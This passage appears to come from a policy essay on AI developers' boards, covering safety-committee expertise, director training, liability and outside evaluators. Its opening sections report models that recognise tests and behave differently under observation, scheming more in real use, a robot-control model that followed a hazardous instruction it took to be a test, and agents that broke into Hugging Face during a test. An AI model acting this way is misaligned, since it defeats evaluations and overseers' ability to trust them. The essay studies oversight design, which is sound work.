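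A model may also behave well because it recognises that it is being tested. Suppose it recognised 400 of the 500 tests and never attempts sabotage when it recognises one. Only the other 100 runs are evidence about normal use, so the bound rises to 3%, or 30,000 attempts a day.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to distinguish records of tests from records of real use. Given one of each, the best model would pick out the test about 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than their predecessors. This shows that models can recognise tests when asked, but it doesn't show how often they do so unprompted.

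It is less clear how much models change their behaviour when they recognise a test. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) cites work by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which models covertly misbehaved more often after researchers suppressed the models' reasoning about being tested. In *SayDo* (2026), a study of models that control robots, one model acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which it suspected a test and in 39% of the others. In one episode, however, a model that suspected a test guessed that the testers wanted it to follow a hazardous instruction, and followed it.

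Vishwarupe and colleagues prove that an average score cannot reveal this kind of difference, however many tests it includes. In their example, a model schemes in 5% of tests, below a limit of 10%, but in 25% of real use. To find the gap, testers have to compare how the model behaves in obvious tests and in conditions that look like real use. An expert could judge whether that comparison was convincing or help to design a better one.

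| Level | Question for the safety team | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Technical literacy | How many attempts a day could this result hide? | The answer is up to 6,000, even if the tests were perfect |
| Working technical knowledge | How many different scenarios did you use, and how many tasks did the model refuse? | There may be far fewer than 500 useful tests |
| Working technical knowledge | If the model never mentioned a test, how do you know it didn't notice one? | A model can recognise a test without saying so |
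| Technical expertise | How many attempts does your grader catch if you plant known examples of sabotage? | A weak grader can make a dangerous model look safe |

Real reports can be misread in the same way. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, looked for sabotage of safety research by four models and found none. With reasoning switched on, Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned in 36% of cases that it might be in a test, an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 17%, and GPT-5 never did. The testers could not read GPT-5's reasoning, so they could have missed any suspicion it expressed there. A director with working technical knowledge would ask whether they could read it, but a literate director might conclude that GPT-5 was the least suspicious of the models.

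An expert would look more closely at the method. The institute's software could rewind a conversation and try again when a model refused or mentioned a test, so counting only the final attempts would understate how often the models suspected a test. Souly and colleagues also report the other attempts. They warn that a model might attempt sabotage only when it was confident it wouldn't be caught, and more tests of the same kind would not solve that problem.

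Sometimes the most important result is missing. Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic's explanation for not publishing the full results of one set of tests on Claude Haiku 4.5. The tests were many variants of three scenarios, and the model often said it recognised them. Anthropic was open about this, but a director at a less candid company would have to notice the omission without being told.

In the example of the 500 runs, a director needs only literacy to notice the 6,000 possible attempts, but needs working technical knowledge to see that the true bound might be 26%. This suggests requiring literacy of every director and working technical knowledge of everyone on the safety committee. The committee also needs access to at least one expert, because members who can spot a doubtful answer may still not be able to tell whether it is wrong.

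### Expert directors and outside advisers

Research on audit committees gives only moderate support for including a financial expert. Before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, companies with financial experts on these committees restated their accounts less often, but later studies mostly did not find this. The case for experts on AI developers' boards therefore depends more on the reasoning above than on statistics.

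In *Board Oversight of AI*, Gesser, Juergens and Regner, partners at the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton, make a good case against designating one director as the AI expert. They argue that few people have both deep knowledge of AI and the other qualities a director needs. They expect the rest of the board to defer to the expert and lose interest in learning about AI. They also point out that experts may have conflicts of interest, such as investments in AI companies or commercial ties to vendors.

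The lawyers offer no data, but the research on Dutch boards supports their worry about deference, at least for financial experts. However, they are writing about companies in general, and say AI is fundamental enough to require an expert at only a very small percentage of them. Frontier AI developers clearly belong to that group. The lawyers also don't want these difficulties to stop a company from appointing a suitable candidate.

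The D&O Diary, a blog on directors' liability, adds that boards have heard similar demands for experts in cybersecurity, climate and supply chains. Its author fears that directors chosen for one subject leave less room for people who know the business. On Anthropic's seven-seat board, two AI experts would fill 29% of the seats. But at an AI developer, knowing the business includes knowing how models behave, so the objection is much weaker there than at a restaurant chain.

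Appointing two experts would reduce the problem of deference, because each could catch the other's mistakes. Suppose each expert would miss a particular flaw 30% of the time. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss it 9% of the time. If they trained in the same laboratory and share its assumptions, both could miss it close to 30% of the time. A company would therefore do better to pair, say, an academic with a former government evaluator. The experts should remain a minority of the board, since banks with many bankers on their boards were more likely to fail in uncertain conditions.

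The six companies that signed the Accord would need 12 experts, two for each company. Finding them seems achievable, but the number of independent candidates may be shrinking because expertise in testing frontier models has increasingly moved into private companies. Scientists from nearby fields, such as the physicist on Anthropic's trust, could fill some of the other committee seats after training.

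A conflict-of-interest rule could require experts to sell any shares in AI developers and bar them from working for the company for two years after they leave the committee. The rule should cover shares in competitors, since an expert who owns them could profit from delaying a release. These conditions would put off some well-qualified people, but that is acceptable because the committee has to judge its company's managers.

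Experts' knowledge can also go out of date during a single term. Christiano cites OpenAI's prediction that AI might be able to fully automate AI research within 18 months, which could change both the models and how they are tested. Short terms would bring in fresher knowledge but remove directors just as they come to understand the company. A longer term with a yearly check that the expert still does technical work would be better.

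Outside advisers solve several of these problems, because a committee can hire specialists in cyberattacks, biology and model behaviour and replace them when their knowledge becomes outdated. Under the SEC's *Standards Relating to Listed Company Audit Committees*, audit committees already have the authority and funding to hire advisers. A safety committee should have the same rights, and should also be able to show its advisers complete test records.

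Advisers cannot vote, though, and they usually answer only the questions the committee asks. The evidence on advisers comes mainly from a few accident inquiries, but the unread reports at Pike River are a good reason to have advisers report to the committee instead of to managers.

### Defining a technical expert

A rule that requires an expert has to say who counts as one. A definition for safety committees might read:

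A technical expert is a member of the safety committee who

- (a) has spent at least three of the past six years testing advanced AI models for dangerous abilities or behaviour, or researching how to test or safeguard them;
- (b) did a substantial part of that work personally;
- (c) has shown examples of it to a reviewer whom the company did not choose; and
- (d) has not worked for the company in the past three years and has no financial interest in any frontier AI developer.

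The numbers of years are judgements, not research findings. OpenAI's Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano seem to meet (a) and (b). Anthropic has disclosed nothing to suggest that the two members of its safety committee meet them, but both could still serve alongside an expert.

Small changes would make this definition much easier to satisfy. The SEC's definition of a financial expert, in eCFR's *§ 229.407 (Item 407) Corporate governance*, requires five attributes but lets people acquire them in four ways, including through "other relevant experience". Similar wording in an AI rule would admit people who have never tested a model.

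| Strict wording | Looser wording, based on the SEC's rule | Who might then qualify |
|---|---|---|
| Tested models personally | Actively supervised people who did | A chief executive whose company had a testing team |
| Tested models or researched how to | Assessed the performance of AI companies | An investor in AI start-ups |
| Three of the past six years | Other relevant experience | A software executive who retired in 2015 |
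| An outside reviewer checks the work | The board decides | Almost anyone the board is willing to name |

Companies could comply with the looser version without lying, and regulators might not look closely. A source familiar with the SEC's reviews told CFO magazine that the agency's staff checked whether companies had made the disclosure about financial experts but did not analyse its quality. Nell Minow, a corporate governance researcher, told the magazine that she saw no evidence that naming an expert was a significant sign of a good audit committee.

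The stricter version would exclude some excellent candidates from counting as experts, such as a statistician who has spent a career finding flaws in medical trials. The statistician could still serve on the committee, but the company could not present them as an expert in testing AI models.

### A mandate or a disclose-or-explain rule

Sarbanes-Oxley is stricter about independence than expertise. A company whose audit committee breaks the independence rules cannot list its shares on an American exchange, but a company without a financial expert only has to explain why. Neither approach has a strong record. The 1999 rules that made companies add independent directors to audit committees brought no measurable gain, and the best direct evidence on the expertise rule comes from 26 companies. The main evidence for a mandate is a study of banks that found better reporting where the law required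 more financial expertise.

Companies also respond to investor pressure when no rule requires them to. After the SEC dropped its proposal on cybersecurity experts, *What's Next for Director Cyber Expertise?* (2023) cited a report by the accounting firm EY in which 61% of companies said they looked for cybersecurity expertise in directors. Finding such directors is harder, however. In a different sample of 1,000 companies, fewer than 15% disclosed a director with experience in the field.

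A disclose-or-explain rule would probably work better for six famous companies than for thousands of ordinary ones, because journalists and researchers would read every explanation. But the rule relies on shareholders to punish companies for poor explanations, and founders control the votes at several of these companies. Powerful chief executives were also less likely to appoint accounting experts, so a voluntary rule may fail at the companies that most need it.

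A sensible compromise would require every safety committee to have at least one expert, and any company with fewer than two to explain why. A company that lost its only expert could have six months to find another. If the rule turned out to be useless, it would have taken up six seats, a small loss given what these committees oversee. The evidence would not justify imposing the same rule on every company that uses AI.

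Securities law would be an awkward place for this requirement, since it mainly covers companies that sell shares to the public, and OpenAI's safety committee belongs to a non-profit foundation. A safety statute such as California's SB 53 could instead apply to whichever body oversees a developer's models.

### Training every director

The Debevoise lawyers agree that all directors need basic AI literacy. That literacy is also the best answer to their worry that other directors will defer to the expert, because a literate director can at least ask the expert to explain. The evidence that training improves oversight is thin. In the most relevant experiment, students who had practised checking others' reports were more likely to support an auditor in a later dispute, but nobody tested whether they were right more often.

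The experiments suggest that a course on AI for directors should concentrate on how tests go wrong, because directors' knowledge of auditing mattered more than their knowledge of accounting. The report on 500 runs would make a good first exercise.

The ECB recommends that bank directors take technology training at least once a year, and directors of frontier AI developers should train at least as often. They also need a briefing whenever the company changes how it tests its models. A director who took a course before models became good at recognising tests might still be reassured by a long run of clean test results.

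India has made independent directors take an examination. According to India Briefing's *India Allows Independent Directors to Retake Online Self-Assessment Proficiency Test*, the government introduced the requirement in October 2019 and removed people who did not pass from its official register of directors, but later let them return and try again. The test covers company law, securities law, basic accountancy and corporate governance (Indian Institute of Corporate Affairs' *Self-Assessment Test*).

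Shriram Subramanian, managing director of InGovern Research Services, warned in Business Standard's *Online test for independent directors may be counterproductive, say experts* that the test might become a box-ticking exercise and that many directors might not want to take it. Board members interviewed for *Proficiency of independent directors* (2024) saw both advantages and drawbacks, but their opinions cannot show whether Indian boards now oversee companies better.

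India's rules also exempted people with more than ten years' experience as directors of larger companies, according to SCC Online. That exemption may be reasonable for a test on company law, which they have had to apply for years. An AI test should have no such exemption, because long service on other boards teaches directors little about AI models.

A pass mark would be hard to justify while nobody knows which questions predict good oversight. Directors could instead work through a realistic safety report with several planted flaws and see which ones they missed. Each director's result could stay private to avoid embarrassment, while the company published how many flaws the safety committee found as a group. Outsiders would learn more from that figure than from an attendance list.

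The six companies could also test whether the training works. If 60 of their directors need it, they could choose 30 at random to take the course first, then give all 60 the same flawed report. The other 30 would take the course afterward. If the trained directors found a key flaw 60% of the time and the others 30%, a trial of this size would have a reasonable chance of detecting the difference, though it could easily miss a smaller one.

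### What directors should be liable for

There is only weak evidence that Delaware's present standard makes directors monitor more carefully. The standard gives them a reason to make sure safety reports reach the board, but does not require them to understand the reports.

A duty to acquire knowledge, as in New Zealand's workplace safety law and the EU's DORA regulation, would fill this gap. A regulator could ask whether an AI developer's directors had taken the training, read the safety reports and sought help with what they did not understand. Research on workplace safety gives such duties some support, but there is still little evidence on whether they have reduced accidents.

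Stricter duties could discourage good candidates. In *Does personal liability deter individuals from serving as independent directors?*, Naaraayanan and Nielsen found that people became less willing to serve on Indian boards after the country introduced personal liability for corporate wrongdoing. This is better evidence than directors' predictions of what they would do, because it concerns what people did. But India's laws and insurance differ from America's, so the effect at an AI developer could be larger or smaller.

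The penalty should therefore depend on what the director failed to do, not on how much damage followed. A director who ignored the training could face a moderate fine or a ban from the committee. Making the same director pay for a catastrophe would achieve little more, since the damages would far exceed anyone's wealth. The threat would also discourage careful people as well as careless ones from serving.

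Under Britain's approach, a regulator could hold the committee's chair responsible for overseeing the tests. But a part-time chair cannot control how staff run them, so it would be fairer to make an executive answerable for the tests and the chair for whether the committee examined them properly. Because the British regime is hard to evaluate, it is only weak evidence for copying its approach.

A safe harbour for experts would be the easiest change. The SEC's version protects the audit committee's financial expert from extra liability, and it also provides that naming an expert does not reduce the other members' duties (eCFR). A similar clause for safety committees would make clear that the other members cannot leave the hard questions to the expert.

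Experts could still face a *Caremark* claim over dangers they recognised and other directors missed. The law could go further and protect any director who reports a concern to the committee in writing and asks for a response, which would give experts a strong reason to speak up. A director who noticed the problem and kept quiet should get no protection. None of the studies covered here tests this kind of safe harbour, but if liability deters candidates, as it did in India, removing some of it should help recruitment.

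### Relying on auditors and regulators instead

Putting scarce experts on boards may be an inefficient use of their time. Twelve people spread over six boards would each see one company's models for a few days a month. A single outside organisation could employ the same people full time, run the same tests on every company's models and compare the results. If the law guaranteed it access, it would not depend on a chief executive for information.

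The evidence for outside supervision is also somewhat better than the evidence for expert directors. Companies' violations fell under outside monitors, though the improvement did not last after the monitors left. No study of expert directors shows as clear a change in companies' conduct.

Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed such a body in July 2026. Developers would submit models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Participation would be voluntary at first and later become a condition of releasing a model in the United States. Hassabis based the idea on FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that supervises American stockbrokers under the SEC's oversight.

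Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, support the general idea but identify several weaknesses. Evaluators who depend on the industry's money could become too lenient, as credit-rating agencies did before the 2008 financial crisis. Developers currently decide, release by release, what outside testers may see. The science of testing frontier models is also unsettled, so a regulator could misread the 500 runs just as a board could. Nguyen and colleagues recommend tying developers' funding to guaranteed access to their models, including those they use only internally, and certifying a company's ongoing testing process instead of a single result.

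Developers may set standards before a regulator does. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three companies hope to launch a standards body without government oversight by early 2027. It could produce common tests quickly, but its members would write the standards for their own models.

Even with a good regulator, the board would still be needed. A review before release would have come too late to stop the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face during a test. Directors can question a plan months before an outside body sees the model, and they can replace a chief executive who ignores the answers. They also have to decide what to do when an auditor finds something worrying that breaks no rule.

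Directors can do this with working technical knowledge if they have a reliable outside evaluator. Without one, they need much more expertise, because nobody else will check the company's methods. The companies and any new regulator will also compete for the same few experts, and an evaluator cannot fairly test a company while sitting on its board. If there are too few experts for both jobs, the evidence favours sending most of them to an independent evaluator with guaranteed access and placing one on each safety committee.
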